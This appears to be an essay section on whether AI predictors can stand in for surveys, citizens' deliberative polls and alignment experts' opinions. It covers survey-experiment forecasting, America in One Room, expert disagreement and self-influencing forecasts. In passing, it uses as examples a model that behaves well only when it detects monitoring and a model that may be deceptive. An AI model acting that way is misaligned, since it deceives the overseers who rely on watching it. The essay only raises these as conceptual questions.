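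### Forecasting survey experiments

Researchers use survey experiments to learn what changes people's answers. They randomly assign people to groups and vary what each group reads. For example, one group might read a message about a vaccine while another gets no message. The difference between the groups' answers is the *treatment effect*.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 476 treatment effects from 70 American survey experiments. They had it simulate the participants, and the simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. In a study of emotions and gender, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, in *Can large language models help predict results* (2024), found correlations of 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

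*Nature* published a revised version of the work by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues in 2026. GPT-4 still predicted results well for studies that were not yet public when its training data ended, so it can't simply have remembered them. But Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. It could often predict which of two messages would work better, but not whether the difference was large enough to matter. Averaging its forecasts with people's worked better than using either alone.

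Language models seem to be worse at predicting interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, than at predicting main effects. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Many moral questions about AI involve interactions. For example, people might want a system to obey its owner in general, but not when obeying puts a stranger at risk.

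The newest models are much better at predicting the size of an effect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models without web access the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked them to forecast the effects. She used only papers whose results came out after each model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly.

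Most effects in economics are small, though, so even an uninformed forecast is often close. Forecasting the average effect from all the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. The mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily, separates the forecasts more clearly:

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
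| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

A forecaster that doubled every true effect would have the same squared error as one that always predicted no effect, so GPT-6 Astra does considerably better than a forecaster that exaggerates the way GPT-4 does. Some of its remaining error is unavoidable because experiments with a limited number of participants measure effects imprecisely. Where the papers gave enough information to calculate it, this imprecision accounted for about two-fifths of GPT-6 Astra's squared error.

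The models also estimated their uncertainty fairly accurately. Vivalt asked them for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, including GPT-6 Astra, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and wider ranges generally went with larger errors. In the earlier set of 59 forecasts, the ranges contained the result only 56% of the time. But Vivalt's sample is small, and she notes that the well-documented studies in it may be the easiest to forecast.

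A simulation can produce realistic survey answers and still mispredict how a message changes them. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 50% to 53%. A simulation that gives 52% without the message and 51% with it is within two points on both figures, but it wrongly predicts that the message lowers support. A simulation that gives 60% and 63% is ten points too high on both but gets the three-point increase right.

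In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small, inexpensive models to simulate 59,508 people in a climate experiment across 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple statistical formulas fitted to real data, but their errors on the treatment effects were twice as large. Li and Ji then chose the prompt that made the simulated answers most realistic, as a researcher without experimental results might. That prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

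The simulations also overestimated how strongly people's beliefs predict their actions. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action in the experiment was 0.11 among real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 in the simulations, depending on the prompt. A forecast that people will stop using an AI system because they say they disapprove of it may therefore be unreliable.

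### Whose answers are hardest to predict?

A forecast can be accurate for a country as a whole and badly wrong about a small group within it. If a predictor is exactly right about 95% of the population but is off by 30 percentage points for the other 5%, its national figure will be off by only 1.5 points.

Dillion and colleagues report that most models at the time failed to capture the views of Americans who were over 65 or highly religious, and that GPT models leaned toward the opinions of liberal, wealthier and highly educated people. The bias doesn't always go in the same direction. Bickley reports that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants in the *Nature* study.

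Telling a model what kind of person to imitate may not help much. Wu and Dreher gave their models an age, gender and student status to adopt for each answer. An age difference of nearly 16 years changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points on the six-point scale.

Differences between countries are even harder to predict. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78% of field experiments but did worse on those about gender or set outside the West. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models' answers to Moral Machine dilemmas match people's well in some languages and poorly in others. Li and Ji couldn't tell from the simulated answers which countries' predictions were reliable. For one of their models, only three countries were in both the top ten for realistic answers and the top ten for accurate treatment effects.

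Groups that publish little text would presumably be hard for a Scientist AI to predict too, since its records would come from much the same sources. It could give a less confident forecast for these groups, so the user would at least know to ask them directly.

### Questions about AI that no survey has asked

Alignment researchers would mostly want forecasts about situations that are new to everyone. For example, they might ask whether an AI system should tell a user that another AI system is lying to them, or whether it should accept being shut down halfway through an operation that someone's safety depends on. Few people have considered such questions, and a model's training data is unlikely to include survey results on them.

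No one seems to have published a test of forecasts on newly written questions like these. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the papers mainly test whether models match human judgments on carefully prepared scenarios. The Moral Machine is about AI, but its results have been public since 2018 and many articles discuss them. Vivalt's forecasts concern results that the models hadn't seen, but economists have studied many similar policies. Hullman, Broska and colleagues say in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) that researchers have little guidance on when simulated answers support valid conclusions about people.

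Researchers could test these predictions directly and fairly cheaply by writing a few hundred questions about how AI systems should behave, in pairs that differ in one important detail, and recording a model's forecasts before surveying anyone. Suppose 70% of people say the plant's system ought to refuse the order when the risk of injury is 2%, and 40% say so when the risk is 0.2%. A model that forecast 65% both times would be five points off on the first question but would miss the entire effect of the risk. Scoring the model on the difference within each pair would reveal this error, while a correlation across all the questions might not.

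The researchers should also ask the same people some of the questions again two weeks later. On an unfamiliar topic, many people may change their answers, which would lower the noise ceiling for forecasts of individual answers. Even a perfect forecast of the survey would then mostly describe first impressions, which people might abandon after they had time to learn about the question and discuss it.

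## Can forecasts of citizens' deliberation stand in for answers about values?

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of the voters in a recent poll thought AI was moving too fast. The poll doesn't show how many would still think so after hearing the arguments on both sides. Researchers could estimate this with a *deliberative poll*, in which they survey a random sample of people, give them time to learn about and discuss an issue, and then survey them again. If a predictor could forecast the results of the second survey, its forecast would be a proxy for what the public would think on reflection.

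### From a random sample to a final questionnaire

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe a large example, America in One Room, which took place in Dallas in September 2019:

1. The research organisation NORC recruited a representative random sample of 526 registered American voters. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).
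2. The participants received briefing materials with the best arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee had checked the materials.
3. Over a long weekend, they discussed the proposals in groups of about 13. The moderators were trained not to reveal their own opinions.
4. Each group agreed on questions to put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
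5. The participants filled in the same questionnaire again in private. They didn't vote in public or try to reach a consensus.

A control group of 844 people answered both questionnaires but didn't receive the materials or join the discussions.

A citizens' assembly also begins with random selection, but its members usually meet over several weekends and then agree on or vote for joint recommendations. British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform had about 160 members. Recommendations are harder to forecast than survey answers because the members help write them, so nobody knows the options in advance.

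### How far opinions moved

Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on the 26 proposals that most sharply divided Republicans and Democrats. The average gap between the two parties' ratings on these fell from 3.9 points to 3.0, while the control group hardly changed. Some of the changes in support were very large:

| Proposal | Party | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
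| Let people brought to the US illegally as children stay | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | Democrats | 89% | 91% |

The parties were less divided to begin with on the other 21 proposals, and they moved significantly closer on only five of them.

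People who started at 0 or 10 moved toward the other side significantly more than similar people in the control group did. Their movement on all 26 proposals is weaker evidence, because someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or go down, so some of this movement would happen if people simply answered the questionnaire twice.

An average can also stay the same while many people change their minds. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three deliberative polls, found that participants often changed places relative to one another instead of all moving in the same direction.

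### Why the second answer might count for more

Most people have little reason to study a policy when their opinion is one among millions, and they mostly discuss politics with people who agree with them. In a deliberative poll, each person is one of a few hundred, has good information, and has to listen to the other side. Supporters therefore think the answers people give after deliberating are closer to what the public would want if it had time to consider the policy.

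Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues on grounds of fairness that people affected by a policy should be able to have a say in it and understand the reasons for it. The research centre houses Fishkin's lab, so it isn't a neutral judge of the method. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, thinks public input could help rebuild trust when Americans have little confidence in the government or technology executives to manage AI.

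The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to make people more extreme, because group members mostly hear arguments for the side the group already favours and want to fit in. Fishkin and colleagues reply that balanced materials and private questionnaires weaken both influences, and their results support this for the issues they tested.

Some sceptics doubt that any collective decision expresses the will of the people. Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* lists their reasons as manipulation, apathy, and the effort it takes to learn about politics. A deliberative poll does much to reduce apathy and ignorance, but whoever writes the briefing could still manipulate the result.

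The new opinions may not last either. PolicyEd (2022), a Hoover Institution education site, says the participants in America in One Room eventually went back to their old views. Fishkin and colleagues say that some effects faded, but that differences in how people intended to vote were still large more than a year later. Supporters of deliberation could explain the fading by saying that people forgot good reasons once they returned to their usual news and friends, while critics could say that the weekend's social pressure had worn off. A forecaster doesn't have to settle which explanation is right, but does have to say whether the forecast is for the last day of the event or a year afterwards.

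### What citizens have discussed about AI

Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab have held several deliberative polls on AI. The lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a poll about chatbots, which had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes another, held in October 2024, about how AI agents should interact with users and how proactive they should be.

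In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a poll on Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports a sample of 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that a month later, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents in a forum that Meta ran with Microsoft, PayPal and other companies. The lab planned another for 2026.

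Governments have begun to do this too. In 2026, a panel of about 150 randomly selected Europeans sent the European Commission 23 recommendations after discussing AI and other subjects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

Many of these questions were about products, such as whether a chatbot may tell offensive jokes or use a person's past conversations. But some questions about agents are close to alignment. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* raises questions about what limits agents should have when they act for someone, and how to trade convenience and speed against privacy and oversight.

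### Simulated citizens and a real panel

No one seems to have published a test in which an AI system registered forecasts before a deliberative poll took place. The closest test is a simulation of a 2017 citizens' panel in South Korea that considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce the panel's result with six language models. For each model they created 498 simulated citizens, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real survey respondent. The simulated citizens answered the question, read short summaries of both sides, and debated in groups of six for three rounds.

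Among members of the real panel who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the materials, and 59.2% after the three-day session. Support among the simulated citizens started between 29% and 89%, depending on the model. After the debates, a majority of the simulated citizens favored stopping in all six models, and the results missed the panel's final figure by 10 to 29 points. Assuming that the panel's initial support wouldn't change would have given an error of about two points.

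The simulated debates also didn't work like real ones. When the simulated citizens saw only their own earlier remarks, they ended up within nine points of where the debates had left them. And 81% to 93% of them switched sides when Jang and colleagues presented an argument as something the simulated citizen had said earlier, but only 10% to 57% did when the same argument was attributed to another participant.

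The simulation was much simpler than the real event, which included experts and moderators, and Jang and colleagues had turned off the models' reasoning. All six models also gave the panel's actual recommendation correctly when asked directly. So the failure shows that a model can give the wrong answer when role-playing citizens even if it gives the right one when asked directly, but it doesn't show how well a model would forecast a result that wasn't in its training data.

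The real panel also changed more than those percentages show, because they exclude undecided members, who fell from 36% of the panel to 3%. As shares of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for stopping from about 28% to 39%. A forecast of no change was therefore very accurate for the split among decided members, but about 20 points too low for support for resuming in the whole panel.

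Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, studied real people instead. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six chatbots for about ten minutes. Most discussed a topic from four earlier deliberative polls, and their average opinions on 65 proposals tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. People who chatted about travel showed no such pattern. Unlike the polls, the chats didn't bring Republicans and Democrats closer together. A few hundred short conversations might therefore give a forecaster a quick clue about the direction of change, though nobody has tested them for this purpose.

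*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) introduced the Habermas Machine, which reads what the members of a group have written, drafts a statement they might all accept, and revises the draft after they criticise it. It helps a group deliberate rather than predicting what the group would conclude, though it is sometimes mentioned as evidence that AI can predict deliberation. Drafting these statements well takes some ability to guess what people will agree to, but the members can correct a bad guess, and a forecaster gets no such help.

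### A forecast in a sealed envelope

The organisers of the next deliberative poll on AI could test a predictor at little extra cost:

1. After the first questionnaire, they give the predictor the answers and the briefing materials. Without the answers it might get even the starting point wrong, since simulated respondents missed ordinary survey results by 12 points on average in Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026).
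2. For each proposal, the predictor gives probabilities for claims such as "At least 60% of participants will support this in the final questionnaire." A series of such claims with different percentages gives an expected result and a range.
3. An independent registry keeps the forecasts sealed until everyone has filled in the final questionnaire.
4. Researchers compare the predictor's errors with those of the baseline "nothing changes", on a measure they chose beforehand.

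Suppose the predictor forecasts that support for three proposals will change by −20, −6 and +12 points, and the actual changes are −30, +2 and +10. Its squared errors total 100 + 64 + 4 = 168, while the baseline's squared errors total 900 + 4 + 100 = 1,004. The predictor's total is 83% lower, even though the baseline did better on the second proposal. The researchers could also calculate the Brier score for the individual claims.

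The predictor should also have to beat a simple rule, such as that the gap between the parties shrinks by a quarter, roughly as it did in America in One Room. A convincing test would need several polls on different subjects. Republicans became more favourable to immigrants on all five of the polarised immigration proposals, so a forecaster who guessed that one trend would have got five directions right.

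Even a perfect forecast would show only what one sample thought. For a share near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of participants. That is about 4 percentage points either way for 500 people, 10 for 100, and 14 for the 52 people from Colorado.

The margin of error is wider if people in the same small group influence one another. If the final answers of people in the same group of 13 had a correlation of 0.05, the margin for 500 participants would rise from 4.4 points to about 5.5. A company that wants to know whether 51% or 49% of the public would accept a risk can't find out from a panel of this size, or from a forecast of what such a panel would conclude.

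### Would a good forecast be enough?

If a predictor passes this test and a company uses its forecasts to decide what its AI systems may do, critics could object that the results depend too much on how someone framed the question and wrote the briefing. Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts have to choose what goes into the materials and that no choice is completely neutral. The choice of question also matters. Meta's guiding questions for the 2025 forum were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them, not whether companies should be building them.

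A predictor can help with this problem by forecasting the result for several briefings, which costs far less than holding several polls. If support for a proposal would be 60% with one fair briefing and 40% with another, these results don't justify claiming that the public supports it. Organisers could check such forecasts by giving one briefing to half of the small groups and the other briefing to the rest.

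A harder objection is that a forecast of how people would vote isn't their consent. A landlord may be almost certain that a tenant would let the plumber in, but still has to ask. If we consult people partly because they are entitled to have a say and to hear the reasons, a forecast can't replace consulting them, however accurate it is, because they haven't said or heard anything.

The best reply is that people could consent to the method. No one can hold a citizens' panel on each of the thousands of value questions that an AI system raises in use. An elected body could allow forecasts for minor questions, require panels for major ones, and check the forecasts by holding panels on a random sample of the minor questions. It could withdraw permission if the forecasts proved poor. The forecasts would then have some authority, but it would come from the elected body and not from their accuracy.

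Published forecasts could also influence the people whose opinions they predict. Someone who reads that 70% of the panel will end up in favour may stop looking for reasons against. In a test, organisers can avoid this by sealing the forecasts. But if a company acts on forecasts, people have good reason to demand that it publish them, and members of later panels will have read them. Organisers could measure the effect by showing the forecast to a randomly chosen half of the groups.

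Finally, a majority can be wrong even after careful discussion, especially about people who aren't taking part. America in One Room included only registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants took part in a discussion of whether they should have to leave the country. A national panel on the chemical plant's system would probably include none of the neighbours who might be injured. A forecast can't correct for this. Organisers could invite the neighbours to speak or give them their own panel, and the law could protect some rights whatever any panel decides.

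### Questions worth putting to a panel

Forecasts of citizens' deliberation are most useful for questions about acceptable risk. Whether getting research sooner is worth a 1% chance that the safety project is flawed depends partly on what people care about, and those who would bear the risk have a strong claim to be heard. The forecasts can also help with some questions about whose values count, such as whether an AI system should give strangers' interests as much weight as its user's. But the organisers answer part of that question when they decide whom to invite. They can't invite future generations, and a panel from one country can't speak for people in others.

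Deliberation is a poor way to find out whether a model is deceptive or whether a theorem about debate is true, since a citizens' panel would mostly repeat what experts told it. Deliberation could help choose a definition of "harmful" for a public rule, but it could not show that a thermostat is an agent.

Questions about risk also depend on facts the panel has to take on trust. Suppose the briefing gives a 5% chance that a model is deceptive, and 70% of the panel would accept that risk. The company learns something useful only if the 5% is about right. If the evidence supports only a range, the company should ask for a forecast at each end of it. If the panel would accept the risk at one end and reject it at the other, the company should get better evidence about the model.

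## Is a forecast of alignment experts' opinions an answer?

Alignment researchers are the obvious people to ask about a conceptual question, such as the earlier one about whether a model that behaves well only when it detects monitoring is misaligned. Citizens' panels are little help with such questions. A predictor could forecast the researchers' answers, though Bengio and colleagues point out that querying it about a communication act would reveal only what a human would say. But if no experiment or proof can settle a question, the opinions of people who have thought hard about it may be the best evidence available.

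### Whose opinion, and when?

Suppose 60% of alignment researchers would call such a model misaligned if someone asked them today. One of them, Priya, has published a definition of misalignment based on harm, so she almost certainly wouldn't. Suppose also that after a year's work on the definition, half of those who now say yes would change their minds, and so would a tenth of those who say no. A good predictor could then give all of these answers:

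| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Priya would call the model misaligned today | 5% |
| A randomly chosen researcher would | 60% |
| Most of 100 randomly chosen researchers would | 97% |
| A review panel of five would, by majority vote | 68% |
| A review panel of five would, unanimously | 8% |
| A randomly chosen researcher would after a year's work | 34% |

The panel figures assume that members are chosen at random and vote independently. A user who asked only whether experts would call the model misaligned could get almost any of these numbers, depending on how the predictor interpreted the question. Someone who accepted every number in the table could still think most of the experts were wrong.

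People can easily confuse a forecast of opinion with a forecast of the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts and successful forecasters. In 2025 it asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that a scenario of rapid AI progress best matched events. The experts' average answer was 23%. In a blog post about the survey, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) presented this as a 23% chance that the scenario would occur. The institute's own report had done the same before critics persuaded the institute to correct the wording.

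The probability an expert gives a scenario can differ greatly from the share of a panel she expects to choose it. For example, an expert might see only a 10% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share is then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 23%.

The forecast of what researchers would say after a year's work is probably closest to what the user wants, because the researchers would have time to find objections that a quick answer misses. It is also the hardest to test, since each test requires a year of a researcher's work. Their answers could depend on what they read and whom they worked with, and a year spent on one approach might make them more attached to it as well as better informed.

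LEAP provides some evidence on how opinions change over time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 people rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that goes up to 10, nine months after first doing so. About 74% stayed within one point of their earlier rating. But one point is the difference between credit cards (7) and electricity (8), and the share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. These people had also had nine months of news but no time set aside to work on the question, so their answers are only weak evidence of what sustained study would do.

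### How much experts disagree

A single expert's opinion depends heavily on which expert you choose. Leaders of five AI companies have put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25%, more than 5%, about 2%, about 0% and 20%, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).

Larger groups disagree too. In LEAP's white paper, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in the US in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected 10%. A predictor that returned only the median forecast would leave out this disagreement.

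Even the direction of expert opinion can depend on who counts as an expert. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) asked readers of an online forum to rate statements that 14 researchers had already rated in private. The scale ran from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). One statement was that, at the margin, work on AI risks involving extreme suffering matters more than work on existential risks. CaML, the research group behind the polls, reports that the researchers leaned toward agreeing (+1.2) and the forum readers toward disagreeing (−1.2).

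A commenter objected that about five of the 14 researchers seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, so the panel didn't represent the field. CaML agreed that its panel was more focused on suffering than most. A predictor could perfectly forecast the opinions of both the panel and the field, but someone would still have to decide which to ask about.

A broader definition of expertise includes people who know less about the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* reports that 78% of surveyed AI experts thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned.

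If learning the arguments makes people worry, a forecast of these experts' views after a year's study should show more concern than a survey today. If instead people who aren't worried don't bother to learn the arguments, a year's study might change very little. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but researchers could test them by giving the material to a random half of a group.

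### Two committees, the same papers

Review panels also disagree, even about finished work. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two separate committees judge the same papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first experiment, which covered about 170 of the 1,678 papers submitted in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, which covered 882 papers in 2021 and in which neither committee knew that the other existed.

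The last column in this table is the overlap we would expect if each committee had picked the same number of papers at random:

| Decision | One committee | The other | Both | Both, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 206 | 195 | 99 | 46 |
| Select for a talk or special mention | 29 | 25 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Flag for ethics review | 23 | 22 | 3 | 0.6 |

The committees reached different decisions on 203 papers (23%), and the other committee would have rejected about half of the papers that one accepted. The 2014 results were similar. The committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding and which raised ethical concerns. Those judgments are probably closer to conceptual and normative questions than acceptance decisions are.

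This limits how accurately anyone can forecast a committee's decision. If the two committees' decisions were like independent draws, even a forecaster who knew every paper's exact chance of acceptance would be right only 77% to 87% of the time, depending on how those chances varied across papers. Someone who always forecast a rejection would be right 77% of the time.

Authors did much worse than that simple rule. Their median estimate of their own paper's chance of acceptance was about 70%, while the actual acceptance rate was about 26%. About a third of the time, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better.

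Beygelzimer and colleagues showed committee members the other committee's reviews of the same paper. In 48% of the responses, members called the paper a borderline case. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. Sometimes one committee had found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed, and a perfect forecast of the second committee's decision would have repeated its mistake.

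### When events catch up with the experts

Nobody can look up whether experts are right about what counts as misaligned, but we can already check some of their forecasts about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, LEAP members forecast AI's top score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

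The test was small, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved only one each, but these were different problems, so together they had already solved three.

The same thing nearly happened again in 2026. In April and May the institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

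The institute had also found that experts underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. Benchmarks may be unusual because developers work hard to raise scores on them, so this record doesn't show that the same experts are too cautious about AI's wider effects. But the errors were in the same direction, so asking more experts with similar views probably wouldn't have helped much.

### Fifty experts who are worth two

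As with forecasts of survey answers, averaging experts' opinions doesn't remove the errors they share, which may come from reading the same papers and making the same assumptions. Suppose n experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation r. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 50 experts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 2.

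| Number of experts | Worth, if r = 0 | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If each expert is typically off by 20 percentage points and their errors are independent, the average of 50 experts will typically be off by about 3 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average will typically be off by about 14. A predictor that forecast that average perfectly would also be off by about 14 points on the question itself.

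A survey wouldn't reveal the problem, because it shows only how much experts differ from one another, and an error they all share doesn't change those differences. To estimate the correlation between experts' errors, researchers need questions whose answers they eventually learn, which is rare for conceptual questions about alignment. The figure of 0.5 is therefore only an illustration, but a high correlation wouldn't be surprising in a small field whose members read and train one another.

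Adding five experts from a field with different assumptions could help more than adding another 950 alignment experts. If the five newcomers' errors also had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, but none with those of the original 50, the two groups together would be worth about 3.6 independent experts. This assumes the newcomers are as accurate as the original 50, which is doubtful if they know little about alignment.

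### What the forecasts are good for

A forecast of expert opinion can still save experts a lot of time. If a laboratory has 300 proposals and its senior researchers can read only 30, a predictor could estimate which ones they would find promising. People can already make some forecasts of this kind. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about 125 alignment researchers rated research directions and accurately guessed how the rest of the field would rate them.

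They were much worse at guessing their colleagues' views on other subjects. Most didn't expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly thought the field saw safety and capabilities work as incompatible. One possible reason is that people with strong views write more. A predictor trained on public writing might make the same mistake.

Forecasts could also help an author find likely objections. Before sending out a proposal, the author could ask the predictor how likely a reviewer is to say that the threat model is unrealistic, or that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. This is useful even if the forecast is wrong about the reviewer, because the author can check whether the objection is good. AI reviewers have already anticipated many of the flaws for which researchers later rejected two AI-written papers.

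A third use is to locate disagreement. Suppose a predictor expects 45% of researchers to accept a safety argument, and 95%, 90% and 50% to accept its three premises. The argument's author should work on the third premise. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey partly to find out where experts disagree most about what will happen if AI automates AI research.

Sometimes the disagreement is about words. CaML found that people who agreed that AI safety neglects non-human suffering tended to mean that this suffering gets little attention for how much it matters. Those who disagreed tended to mean that it gets more attention than most people would give it, which could also be true.

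But much of the disagreement about AI risk seems to be about how the world works. *Why They Disagree (2025)* classifies the premises behind disagreements about existential risk. About 40% are causal claims, 26% are forecasts, 11% are value judgments and 4% are definitions. If this classification is roughly right, a predictor could often help more by estimating the disputed facts than by forecasting which side experts would take.

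Forecasts of expert opinion are least reliable for new ideas. Reviewers already disagree about which papers are outstanding, and a predictor has few similar cases to learn from when an argument is unfamiliar. Screening can also reject an idea only because researchers haven't worked on it yet. If 5% of researchers would endorse an argument today and 60% would after a year's work on it, a laboratory that screens proposals by today's opinion will never do that work. The laboratory could reduce this risk by reading some proposals at random, or by asking the predictor for latent claims that might change the experts' minds. The second approach uses the predictor more as a source of arguments than as a poll.

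### When experts read the forecast

Suppose a predictor's published forecast is that 60% of researchers will accept a new safety argument, but only 50% would have accepted it if the forecast had not been published. If reading the forecast moves the result 40% of the way toward the forecast figure, 54% will accept the argument. The forecast's error falls from ten points to six without any improvement in the predictor. If each researcher's own probability moves 40% of the way toward a published probability, the spread of their answers also shrinks by 40%, so the field looks closer to consensus than it was.

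Bengio and colleagues address part of this problem by treating the release of a prediction as an *intervention*, an action that sets a quantity instead of observing it. Someone who sees a barometer fall can expect rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause any. Similarly, if the software around the predictor sets the released number to 90%, that gives the predictor no new evidence about the past. The number can only affect later events, such as what experts say after reading it.

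The predictor therefore has to learn to answer questions such as "How likely is the panel to accept this argument if the system publishes a forecast of 90%?" Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small test cases in which a prediction affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the training data.

They also want the released number to remain correct once readers have reacted to it. If y is the claim, x is the context, and Q(y | x) is the predictor's probability, the system should look for a number q such that

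q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

where "do" marks the intervention. Their example is a price forecast, which should match the price after traders have seen the forecast. For a panel of experts, several numbers might pass, or none:

- *Several.* Undecided members follow the forecast. If the system releases 80%, the panel has an 80% chance of accepting the argument, and if it releases 30%, the chance is 30%. Both numbers pass.
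- *None.* Members distrust the predictor and push back. If it releases anything above 50%, the chance of acceptance is 30%, and otherwise it is 70%. No number passes, and the closest is 50%, which is off by 20 points.

When several numbers pass, the software around the predictor chooses between them using explicit criteria that people can audit. If none passes, the software can release the number with the smallest mismatch. These rules are sensible for a forecast, but with the undecided panel, whoever writes the criteria would partly decide what the experts end up thinking. The number released would not affect how good the argument is.

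Publishing a prediction about a proof can't make the proof valid or invalid, but it might change what mathematicians say about it. This is a good reason to ask the predictor about the claim itself whenever possible, even if the answer is less certain.

Training doesn't reward the predictor for influencing experts, but Bengio and colleagues allow later datasets to include the effects of its released answers as ordinary records. If 40 researchers read a forecast and repeat it in their papers, the next predictor's data will contain 40 statements that agree with the forecast. The predictor would have to infer from their dates and sources that they might all come from that forecast. A laboratory could make this easier by recording researchers' answers before showing them the forecast.

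## Can a predictor say more than the experts it learned from?

A researcher who asks a predictor whether a claim is true, rather than what people think of it, hopes for a better answer than a poll would give. To give one, the predictor has to do more than report what experts would say, even though most of its data consists of people saying things.

The two answers can certainly differ. Suppose x is as likely to be true as false. Experts would endorse it 95% of the time if it is true and 70% of the time if it is false, perhaps because their textbooks take it for granted. The chance that they endorse it is

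0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.825

or about 83%. If they do endorse it, the probability that it is true is

(0.5 × 0.95) / 0.825 ≈ 0.58

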